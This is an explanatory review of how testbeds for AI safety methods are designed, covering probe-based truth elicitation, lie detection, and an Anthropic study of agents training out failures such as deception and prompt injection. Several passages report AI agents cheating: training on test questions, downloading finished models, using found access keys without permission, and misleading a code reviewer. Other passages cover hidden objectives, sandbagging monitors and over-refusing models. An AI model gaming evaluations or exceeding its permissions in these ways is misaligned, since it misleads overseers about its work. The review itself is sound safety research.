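In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that have unlabeled examples but none of the other knowledge in the table. They suspected that earlier results were too optimistic. For example, Wen, Ankner and colleagues did well without labels on tasks that included judging solutions to GSM8K math problems. Each solution is plainly right or wrong, and little else about it is salient to the model.

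Under the study's rules, a method may use unlabeled examples of the hard task, labeled examples of a much easier task, and a language model that has had no chat training. It may not use information about which misleading features the training data contain, what share of the labels are true, or which examples have an objective answer. The researchers grade it on held-out examples with true labels. They also report ceilings obtained using the forbidden information.

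In all the methods, the model judges claims without writing out any reasoning. The prompting methods use the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a truth score. One of them, *bootstrapped few-shot*, puts examples in the prompt and labels them with the model's own answers from the previous round.

The probing methods read the model's internal features. The researchers write each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and record the features φ⁺ and φ⁻ at the end of each version. They then subtract the average of each group:

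φ̂⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and φ̂⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

This removes the difference between the words "yes" and "no" themselves. Most of what remains should depend on whether the claim is correct. A probe is a direction in this space of features, and the study chooses it in several ways:

- *CCS* (contrast-consistent search) looks for a direction that gives the two versions of each claim opposite and confident scores.
- *PCA* (principal component analysis) takes the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most.
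- The *easy-to-hard* probe trains on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

Nothing in CCS or PCA refers to truth, so both can settle on any other yes-or-no property that the model represents strongly.

### Features that are more salient than truth

In Canavan and colleagues' simplest test, the model was given two solutions to a math problem and had to pick the more correct one. The researchers added a distraction that favored one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation and question marks changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of a solution changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's answer had the largest effect because an opinion is more salient to the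 model than punctuation or grammar.

That test is a little unfair, because a professor's answer to a math problem is good evidence outside the testbed, and a method without labels cannot detect that this professor is right only half the time. The other two datasets avoid this problem because their prompts specify which property to judge.

LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still did. Only ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the scores of many probes, avoided this.

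An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned the facts needed to judge many PolitiFact statements, which could explain part of the failure on LIAR. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the results on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites, because judging whether a comment is sexually explicit takes no outside knowledge. When that was the task, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped few-shot matched the *toxicity* labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

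Developers already know about flattery, political bias and toxicity, and could remove the professor's remark from a prompt before the model sees it. Banning methods from using this knowledge is too strict for these biases themselves. The ban makes sense if they stand in for biases that nobody has noticed yet, which is how the study uses them. A method designed to ignore professors' remarks would pass the test without being any safer against an unknown bias.

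### Unbalanced training sets

If every claim in the training set is wrong, every version ending in "yes" is false and every version ending in "no" is true. Subtracting each group's average should therefore remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "yes" and "no", leaving little for the probes to detect.

On GSM8K, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

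They also tried a more realistic task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The data come from Ctrl-Z, an earlier experiment in which an AI agent either did its assigned task honestly or tried to download and run a dummy malware file. The score is AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5.

When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored above 0.75. Its score of 0.87 didn't depend on the share of safe sequences, because the probe never trains on the command sequences. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

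Scores were low even with balanced data. The researchers' blog post on the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a method that sorts them by length does little better than guessing.

The dataset also contains an accidental clue. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method that detected the weaker model's style could score well without recognizing malice, so the 0.87 may be somewhat too high.

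AUROC doesn't capture part of what makes rare failures hard to catch. It measures only how well a method ranks cases by suspicion, so the method never has to decide how many to flag, which would require some idea of how common attacks are. If one sequence in a set of 1,000 is malicious, a method with an AUROC of 0.87 would still rank about 130 safe sequences, on average, as more suspicious than the malicious one. A testbed that imitates monitoring for rare attacks should therefore also report how many attacks a method catches when reviewers can check only a fixed number of cases.

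### Questions without an answer

For the last test, the researchers mixed math solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and political claims scores in between. The researchers measured this as follows:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

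G is the scores on math, P is the scores on politics, Var is the variance and μ is the average. A method that gives right solutions a score of 1, wrong ones −1 and every political claim 0 has a relative confidence of 1. If it also spreads the political claims between 1 and −1 in the same way, its relative confidence drops to 0.5. The last term penalizes a method that only separates math from politics.

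Several methods ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. When the two averages are equal, a figure below 60 percent means the political scores varied at least two thirds as much as the math scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell math from politics. Bootstrapped few-shot ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct, probably because each round of examples reinforced a slight leaning from the previous round.

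Canavan and colleagues concede that the mix is unrealistic because math and politics are so easy to tell apart. The mix also covers only one kind of unanswerable question. A developer is likely to worry more about technical questions that have answers the model doesn't know. These may look just like the answerable questions, so people would find them harder to remove in advance. A method also could not pass by learning to recognize political text.

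### Combining methods, and how the rankings change

The researchers hoped that combining methods would help. If an unsupervised method finds the wrong feature first, a collection of probes might still include the right one, and easy labeled examples might identify it. They tried three combinations:

- One probe trained on the CCS objective and the easy labels together.
- *Consensus ensembles* of 128 or 256 probes. The probes join one at a time, and any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half the training examples has its vote reversed.
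- *Easy-weighted ensembles*, in which probes that do better on the easy task count for more. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5.

The combinations sometimes helped, but not reliably. On the unbalanced command data with the larger model, they did worse than the easy-to-hard probe alone. Two other repairs did not help against the professor's opinion either. Grouping similar examples before subtracting averages made no appreciable difference, and rescaling the probes in an ensemble to have equal variance lowered accuracy.

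No method stayed ahead when the test changed:

| Test | What did best or avoided the failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR, asked for political leaning | Every method | Nothing |
| LIAR, asked for factual accuracy | PCA ensembles | Other methods followed political leaning |
| Civil Comments, asked for explicitness | Bootstrapped few-shot | Other methods, PCA ensembles included, followed toxicity |
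| Commands, smaller model, balanced training | CCS reached 0.75 | Easy-to-hard scored 0.67 |
| Commands, larger model, 99 or 100% safe | Easy-to-hard, at 0.87 | No other method passed 0.75 |
| Math mixed with politics | None | Too much confidence on politics |

A team would prefer PCA ensembles if it tested only on LIAR, but bootstrapped few-shot if it tested only on Civil Comments. Tests on clean, balanced data can still rule out methods that fail under good conditions, but they are a poor guide to which of the remaining methods to deploy.

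The study did not test fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods, and some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change what is salient. Burns and colleagues trained probes with true labels on the large model's features and averaged 72 percent accuracy on a group of language tasks. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, probes trained the same way reached 78 percent. Fine-tuning on true labels gave 82 percent. Fine-tuning on imperfect labels thus made the truth easier for a simple probe to find. Nobody has shown that this works when political leaning or toxicity is more salient than the truth.

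### Where the study still uses true answers

Canavan and colleagues use ground truth in two decisions about the probes.

A probe reads only one of a model's many layers. The researchers chose the layer where CCS did best on unaltered GSM8K, which they could identify only with true labels. This is fair for the other datasets, since developers could do the same, but it leaks label information into the tests built from GSM8K.

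The other decision was which direction of a probe to treat as true. CCS and PCA can separate claims into two groups without indicating which is true. The researchers used whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, so a probe that would have scored 0.3 counts as 0.7. A developer could settle the direction with a few labels if the probe is good. Five labels would identify the right direction about 94 percent of the time for a probe that is right on 80 percent of cases, but a probe that is right on only 60 percent would need about 65 labels for similar confidence.

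Choosing the direction this way can only raise a probe's score, so the failures are more convincing. The effect of choosing the layer is less clear, because the best layer for clean math might be one where a professor's opinion easily overwhelms the signal for truth, and another layer might have been more reliable. Choosing the layer on clean data also favors CCS on that data, which can exaggerate its drop on altered data. But the prompting methods use neither a layer nor a direction, and they were also unreliable, so the main conclusion that no tested method is dependable seems sound.

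Comparisons between methods are less reliable. The choice of direction gives CCS and PCA an advantage over prompting and the easy-to-hard probe, which must identify the true answers without that help. It also weakens the good result from training only on wrong solutions, because a developer who had only wrong solutions would still have to find out which direction of the probe indicates a correct one.

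### When the model has already read the answers

Even when an experiment withholds labels, the model keeps what it learned beforehand. Its original training text may include the test questions, or people discussing very similar ones. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage* and give the example of SciQ, a set of simple science questions. GPT-4's training text very probably contained questions like these in some form. Future models, however, may learn superhuman skills by trial and error, without reading examples of people using them, and such skills may be harder to draw out.

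Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model would predict. On seven language tasks, prompting with five correctly labeled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many such examples, but only for the largest models. With weak labels, prompting the largest models matched or beat plain fine-tuning, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat both. If the conjecture is right, testbeds made from public exam questions make prompting look better than it is. The math results of Canavan and colleagues may do the same, because GSM8K has been public since 2021, three years before Llama 3.1.

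Burns and colleagues used image models to test whether weak-to-strong generalization depends on leakage. They took DINO models, which learn from images without category labels, and trained a simple classifier on their features using labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker image model. They measured accuracy on ImageNet.

| Student | AlexNet | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with true labels | PGR |
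|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor even though they had never seen a category label during their original training. Weak supervision can therefore draw out knowledge that a model never saw anyone express. But the experiment does not test the conjecture about prompting, because these models can't be prompted. It does not test fine-tuning either, because the students' features stayed fixed. The task, sorting photographs into familiar categories, is also very different from superhuman research.

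Later work gives the idea some theoretical support. Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain assumptions, a strong two-layer network can learn a task from a weak supervisor by drawing on its earlier training, while keeping its other abilities. Their experiments on synthetic data agree with the proof. They did not compare prompting with fine-tuning, and a two-layer network is far simpler than a language model.

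There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests the conjecture. A direct test would compare prompting and fine-tuning on equally difficult tasks, only some of which the model had read about. Leaving string theory out of a model's training data, as has been proposed, would make this possible but would be very expensive. Using questions written after the training data were collected would be cheaper, but the model would still have read people's solutions to similar questions.

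### No training on the failure being tested

Some testbeds, like the measurement tampering benchmark, forbid methods from training on examples of the failure they are supposed to catch. The rule imitates the situation of a developer facing a failure that nobody has seen before, or that people have seen but not recognized.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (2025) compared methods on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, the best way to make the models honest was to fine-tune them on data unrelated to the tests. Training them to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65 percent.

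Detecting lies without examples from the tests was harder to improve. Simply asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82. Asking a model that had gone through the honesty training gave the best result, 0.88. Probes and other techniques that use a model's internals did worse than these simple methods.

Unrelated training data worked much better in *Spilling the Beans* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors, then questioned it about hidden objectives given in its instructions. The model's detection score, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.98, according to the same digest. It revealed 28 to 100 percent of the details of its objective, depending on the task, up from none. It still pursued the objectives, so the training improved only its answers under questioning.

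In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to fit a method to the test. They collected lies from open models in 12 settings, including false facts, flattery and pretended inability. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect half the types of lie and tested them on both halves.

| Gemma 3 detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, on the types later used for training | 0.60 |
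| After fine-tuning, on the same types | 0.95 |
| After fine-tuning, on the other types | 0.70–0.75 |

On the other types, the fine-tuned detector was barely better than prompting. A testbed that allowed examples of every type would have made fine-tuning look like a near-complete solution. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped the detector with deliberately bad chess, but training on false facts did not help it with role-play. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone, although on a different set of lies.

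The labels in this experiment are uncertain. About a quarter changed when the researchers had GPT-5 recheck them, and a model that changes its answer to agree with a user may not be lying. *Spilling the Beans* may have done so much better partly because its models had hidden objectives in their instructions and only needed to admit them. A model that followed a misleading hint may have no access to the reason for its answer, so training it to confess would have little effect.

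Splitting the failures in half, as Hopkins and colleagues did, is probably closer to deployment than banning all examples. Developers will have records of past failures and will want protection against new ones. They will also often know what kind of failure they fear, even without examples. In a 2025 study of AI agents sabotaging machine learning research, which the November digest also covers, a general monitor detected deliberate underperformance with an AUROC of 0.60, while a monitor specific to that behavior reached 0.90. Testbed designers can reasonably let a method use a description of the failure, but they should then report separately how the method does on failures that nobody thought to describe.

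## Where training data may come from and what a method may not damage

A method that uses no labels can still get its answers from a stronger model. If a small model flatters its users, for example, researchers can train it to imitate a much better model's replies. This is called *distillation*, and it is often the easiest fix. But the developers of the most capable model have no better model to copy, so a testbed meant to find methods for them has to ban distillation from stronger models. Otherwise, distillation may outperform the methods those developers could use.

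A testbed for ordinary engineering doesn't need this ban. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU to train a raw language model to do well on a chosen benchmark. The agents could take data from almost anywhere, but they could not train on the benchmark's test questions, alter the grading code or submit a different model.

Some agents broke the rules by training on test questions or by downloading a finished version of the model instead of training their own. The official finished versions averaged 51.1 percent across the seven benchmarks and the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, so an undetected download would have more than doubled that agent's score. Agents also used access keys they came across to generate training data without permission, so testbeds need to enforce limits on data sources as well as state them.

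### When a suitable teacher exists

The argument against stronger teachers does not apply to all teachers. A company training a new flagship model will usually still have the previous one. The old model is less capable, but it has finished its safety training and the company has watched it in use for months. It may therefore be better than the half-trained new model at showing how to answer a user who wants flattery. The company may also have specialized models, such as one that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

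Banning these teachers is too strict, because developers will have them. An older teacher does bring back the problem of weak supervision, but that is a reason to test such teachers rather than exclude them. The ban also doesn't match the situation of a company that makes small models and can get data from much larger ones. A testbed could report separate results for training without any teacher and for training with a teacher that is less capable overall than the student.

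### Ten failures and no outside help

The most detailed evidence on these rules comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that correct ten known failures in small open models. The paper now has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

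| Failure | What the model does | Model | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressed | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Grants harmful requests in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
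| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
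| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score, and then tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the distance to a perfect score:

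gap closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

This measure resembles the performance gap recovered, but the top of the scale is a perfect score, so nobody has to train a ceiling model. The agents tried to raise its geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent, but the geometric mean is 20 percent. If the score on any benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero.

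The agents could see their scores after every attempt. That would be a leak in a testbed for tasks nobody can grade, but developers have these public benchmarks and can use them just as freely. The strict rules were about what went into the training data. Before a method could run, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read its code and checked three things:

- no training data came from the agent itself or from any frontier model;
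- no model larger than the one in training generated data;
- the method used no benchmark data in any form.

Chen and colleagues banned stronger teachers so that any gain would come from the method itself. By that reasoning, the ban is meant to make methods comparable. It also happens to match a frontier developer's situation, except that it would stop the developer from using its own previous flagship model as a teacher.

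The rules allowed some data sources, including public datasets, which 88 percent of the methods used. One public dataset the paper mentions, UltraChat, consists of conversations generated with ChatGPT, so a method that trained on its replies would still be learning from another company's model.

About 74 percent of the methods used answers from the model being trained as training data. A model that gives in under pressure often answers correctly without it, and those correct answers can serve as training targets. This approach suits failures where the model can already behave well, but it is less promising where the model lacks the knowledge to produce a good answer in any setting.

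### Keeping benchmark questions out of the training data

The agents knew which benchmarks counted and how the untrained model scored on each, as human researchers would, but they never saw the test questions. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, which tested the same kind of failure in a new setting. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, had the model use software tools.

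On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They tested the chosen ones with Petri, an open-source tool that uses an AI model to create scenarios meant to draw out the bad behavior over several turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

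A ban on test questions must also cover rewritten versions, because a model can learn nearly as much from a paraphrase as from the original. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) reserves questions, answers, grading rubrics and any transformation of them for evaluation. Even this wording leaves the boundary vague, because training data against sycophancy will contain users with mistaken opinions, just as sycophancy benchmarks do. One agent in the August study planned to plant false beliefs in its prompts the way a benchmark does, and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

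After the runs, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor search the agents' work for cheating. It found 39 attempts, or 2.4 percent of the methods. The most common kind, with 26 cases, was resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Ten attempts involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer. None of the 39 is among the methods the study reports.

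Stating the bans seems to matter even though agents sometimes break them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) took the PostTrainBench instructions and removed four rules that explicitly forbade particular cheats. One agent then trained on the test set, and another inspected the test set and changed the training data to match. Accuracy was far higher than under the original rules. The trial had only a handful of runs, and the reported counts of how many cheated are inconsistent, so it can't show how common the behavior is.

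### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt per idea

For comparison with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules about data. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds.

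The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, according to Anthropic, the human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average. The agents' best method closed 82 percent, but that compares an average with a maximum. The agents' method was only about 20 percent better than the best human idea.

The rules also favored the agents. A researcher submitted a written idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Luck probably raised the highest of those 150 noisy scores. The geometric mean made a single attempt even riskier, because an idea scored zero if it failed to improve just one benchmark, and a researcher without feedback couldn't find out which benchmark needed work. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on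 general abilities and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers in the April study by Wen and colleagues could at least tune their methods.

The agents' advantage may have come more from repeated attempts than from better ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best automated method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, and they differed mainly in refinements. In another experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

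### Changing which training methods the agents may use

Chen and colleagues reran the search for sycophancy on Qwen3.5-2B under three stricter rules, keeping the bans on stronger teachers and benchmark data. The table shows the share of the gap that the best method closed overall and on two of the three benchmarks.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Giving feedback | Social flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
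| Any training method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation, freely built data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, freely built data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |

*Supervised fine-tuning* shows the model a prompt and a written answer, and adjusts it to make each word of the answer more likely. Under the public-data rule, agents could select and mix existing datasets but had to use the examples word for word. When they could build data freely, they could also write templates and use the model's own answers.

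*Self-distillation* adds a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. Instead of learning one correct word at a time, the student learns to match the probabilities the copy gives to every possible next word. A standard measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) × log[P(w) / Q(w)]

Here P(w) is the copy's probability for the word w, Q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. The result is zero when the two agree exactly. To reduce sycophancy, agents can give the copy a plain question and give the student the same question with the user's mistaken opinion attached. Training the student to match the copy teaches it to ignore the opinion. Agents can also apply the term to ordinary requests, which keeps the student from losing its original abilities.

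With every training method allowed, the winning recipe used *activation steering* to improve the teacher, which was a copy of the student. Steering changes a model's internal features while the model produces text. The agents pushed the copy's features away from the direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the student to match it. Afterwards, the student could answer the same way without steering. When the rules banned steering, the winner still used self-distillation, but with an unsteered copy. When they banned self-distillation too, the agents could only improve the examples, which helped little.

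Allowing one technique besides supervised fine-tuning raised the best result on sycophancy from 4.5 to 18.7 percent. A team that allowed only fine-tuning might have concluded that little can be done about sycophancy in this model. The run with freely built data proposed more methods than any other, so lack of effort does not explain its failure.

Scoring by geometric mean makes the difference between the rules look larger. With an ordinary average of the two benchmarks in the table, the best rule scores 51 percent and the worst 19, a ratio of less than three. The overall scores differ by a factor of almost six, because a low score on one benchmark sharply reduces the geometric mean.

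The evidence covers one failure, one model and one run per rule. Chen and colleagues also did not test these methods on the hidden benchmark or in Petri audits, so the results show how high the agents could push the score but not how well the methods generalize.

Another experiment on the same failure suggests how much chance matters. It varied what the agents could consult while searching and compared the best scores after 150 methods. The full setup reached 23.3 percent. Agents without access to one another's results reached 17.1 percent. Agents without internet reached 20.7 percent, or 29.4 percent if they had a literature review prepared in advance. But when Chen and colleagues repeated a single setup, the results varied by more than the gaps between setups. The 7.7 points between unrestricted training and self-distillation could therefore be chance. The 14.2 points that self-distillation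 added to fine-tuning on freely built data are better evidence of a real effect, while the difference between the two kinds of data means very little.

Chen and colleagues also tried requiring new ideas, using an AI judge to reject any proposal it rated as not surprising enough. The best benchmark score rose from 23 to 34 percent on sycophancy but stayed at 41 percent on power seeking. In the Petri audits, however, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the best method found without the rule, while the novel method for sycophancy was less safe than its counterpart and only slightly safer than the untrained model. Benchmark scores alone would therefore suggest that the rule helps with sycophancy rather than power seeking, the reverse of what the audits found.

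### What happens when only one benchmark counts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a search needs several benchmarks. They had a team of agents work on prompt injection and scored them on only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, taken from an online game called Tensor Trust, it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, the negative figure meaning that training made the model worse.

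The researchers conclude that the method had learned superficial features of one benchmark. But they also report that on InjecAgent, the benchmark with software tools, it closed 69.4 percent of the gap, almost as much as on the benchmark it was developed for. The method transferred very well to one new test and not at all to two others. Perhaps Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent hide their instructions in similar ways. Testing on a single hidden benchmark would have been misleading, because the choice of benchmark would have determined whether the method appeared to transfer.

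A larger version on jailbreaks gave clearer results. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks. Half the agents on the HarmBench team found a method that closed at least 69.3 percent of the gap. The equivalent figures were 24.2 percent for JailbreakBench and 79.2 percent for StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three measures it had not trained for. The average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with one measure rising and two falling.

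One of the three measures in that average is the share of harmless prompts the model still answers, so if a model became safer but less helpful, the changes would partly cancel out. But two of the three measures fell for every team, so each winner did worse on at least one of the other jailbreak benchmarks.

Using several benchmarks reduces this problem but does not remove it. In one test, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points on the leaderboards for deception and prompt injection, and audited the resulting models with Petri, where lower scores indicate safer models.

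| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in safety in the audits came between the bottom and the middle of the benchmark scores. Higher scores brought little or no further improvement. With only four methods per failure, the researchers can't tell whether the gains stop or slow down. Still, small differences at the top of such a leaderboard are a weak reason to prefer one method over another.

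### How much damage the capability check can miss

Training that removes one failure can make a model worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every trained model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 math problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as formatting requirements. They rejected a method if the 95 percent confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

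Small tests have wide intervals. If the untrained model answers 70 percent of 200 questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 76 percent. If training lowers the score to 57 percent, the new interval runs from 50 to 64 percent. The two intervals still just overlap, so the method passes despite a 13-point drop. With 300 questions, a method could still pass after a drop of almost 11 points. Chen and colleagues likewise put the smallest drop the check can catch at roughly 11 to 13 points, and write that the check "rules out a collapse" but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

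The winning methods did seem to cause damage below this limit. IFEval scores fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Math scores fell by 10 points for reward hacking and 5 points for social bias. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten IFEval scores would be very unlikely to fall if training had no effect on following instructions. The current version of the paper accordingly says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, while the earlier version left out "largely".

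A check like this reflects a real deployment constraint, since nobody will release an assistant that has lost a tenth of its ability to follow instructions. The study's version is too loose to enforce that constraint. Researchers could make it stricter with little extra work. Both models answer the same questions, so researchers could compare them question by question and look only at those where training changed the result. They could also run a much larger test on just the few leading methods, which wouldn't slow down the search.

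The check also covers only three abilities, so a method could pass it while harming the model's writing, its use of tools or its knowledge of languages other than English.

### A limit on refusing harmless requests

In the jailbreak experiment with single benchmarks, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without this limit, the search would have rewarded methods that made the model useless, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe against jailbreaks. Methods that broke the limit closed 80.1 percent of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6 percent for methods that respected it. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 percent. In the worst case, a model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests, when the limit required 58 percent.

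These figures compare groups of methods, but in two longer runs the limit determined which individual method won. In each run, twelve agents spent a week correcting ten failures at once in a larger open model, and Petri audits provided the score. The score multiplied the share of failures that improved by the geometric mean of the gap closed on those failures, so one failure that stayed the same would lower the total without reducing it to zero.

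On GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it for refusing too much. The best accepted submission scored 21.6. The rejected model was safer on nine of the ten failures, often by a wide margin. On self-harm, for example, it closed 58 percent of the gap, compared with 13 percent for the accepted one. Every submission that scored between the two also exceeded the limit on refusals.

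The limit on unjustified refusals was strict. A judge rated each conversation from 1 (no refusals, or only justified ones) to 10 (refusing a plainly harmless request). A submission failed if the confidence interval for its average rating lay entirely above a threshold set from the untrained model. The threshold for GLM-4-32B was 1.024, and the rejected winner averaged 1.87.

On Qwen2.5-72B, a much smaller difference in refusal scores decided the outcome. The winning model scored 38.7 for safety and averaged 1.015 on refusals. The refusal limit excluded another model that scored 42.8 for safety and averaged 1.034 on refusals. A difference of 0.019 on a ten-point scale is far too small for users to notice, and another round of audits might have reversed the decision.

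Developers need a limit on how much a method may increase refusals, because refusing more is the easiest way to make a model look safer, and users want a helpful assistant. But some developers would accept a small measurable increase if the model became much safer on self-harm. A testbed could report the best safety score at several permitted levels of refusal and let each developer choose.

The runs on larger models had three further checks:

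- *Coherence*: the model must still produce sensible text, since a judge finds nothing harmful in gibberish.
- *Awareness of testing*: the model must not become more likely to recognize an audit, because it could then behave well only while being tested.
- *No trade-offs*: no failure may get significantly worse, even if the others improve.

The rule against trade-offs led to only two rejections in the GLM run and none in the Qwen run. The refusal limit caused most rejections in both runs. The main conflict in these runs was between safety as a whole and helpfulness, rather than between different kinds of safety.

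### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In most of the study, a very capable agent repairs a much weaker model. A frontier developer would instead use existing models to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model in training. The two are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 respectively on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The early Opus had some training on alignment data but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

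Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once. It used Petri audits both to score solutions and to check the limits on refusals and awareness of testing. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

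This is the closest match to deployment in the study, because the researcher is weaker than the model it trains and a company has released that model. The comparison with the released version is uneven, though, because Sonnet 5 could try dozens of solutions against the same audit that provided the final score. In the main experiments, Petri was a separate test that played no part in choosing methods. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with problems outside the ten failures, such as political bias. Chen and colleagues did not test whether extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks would undo the improvement.

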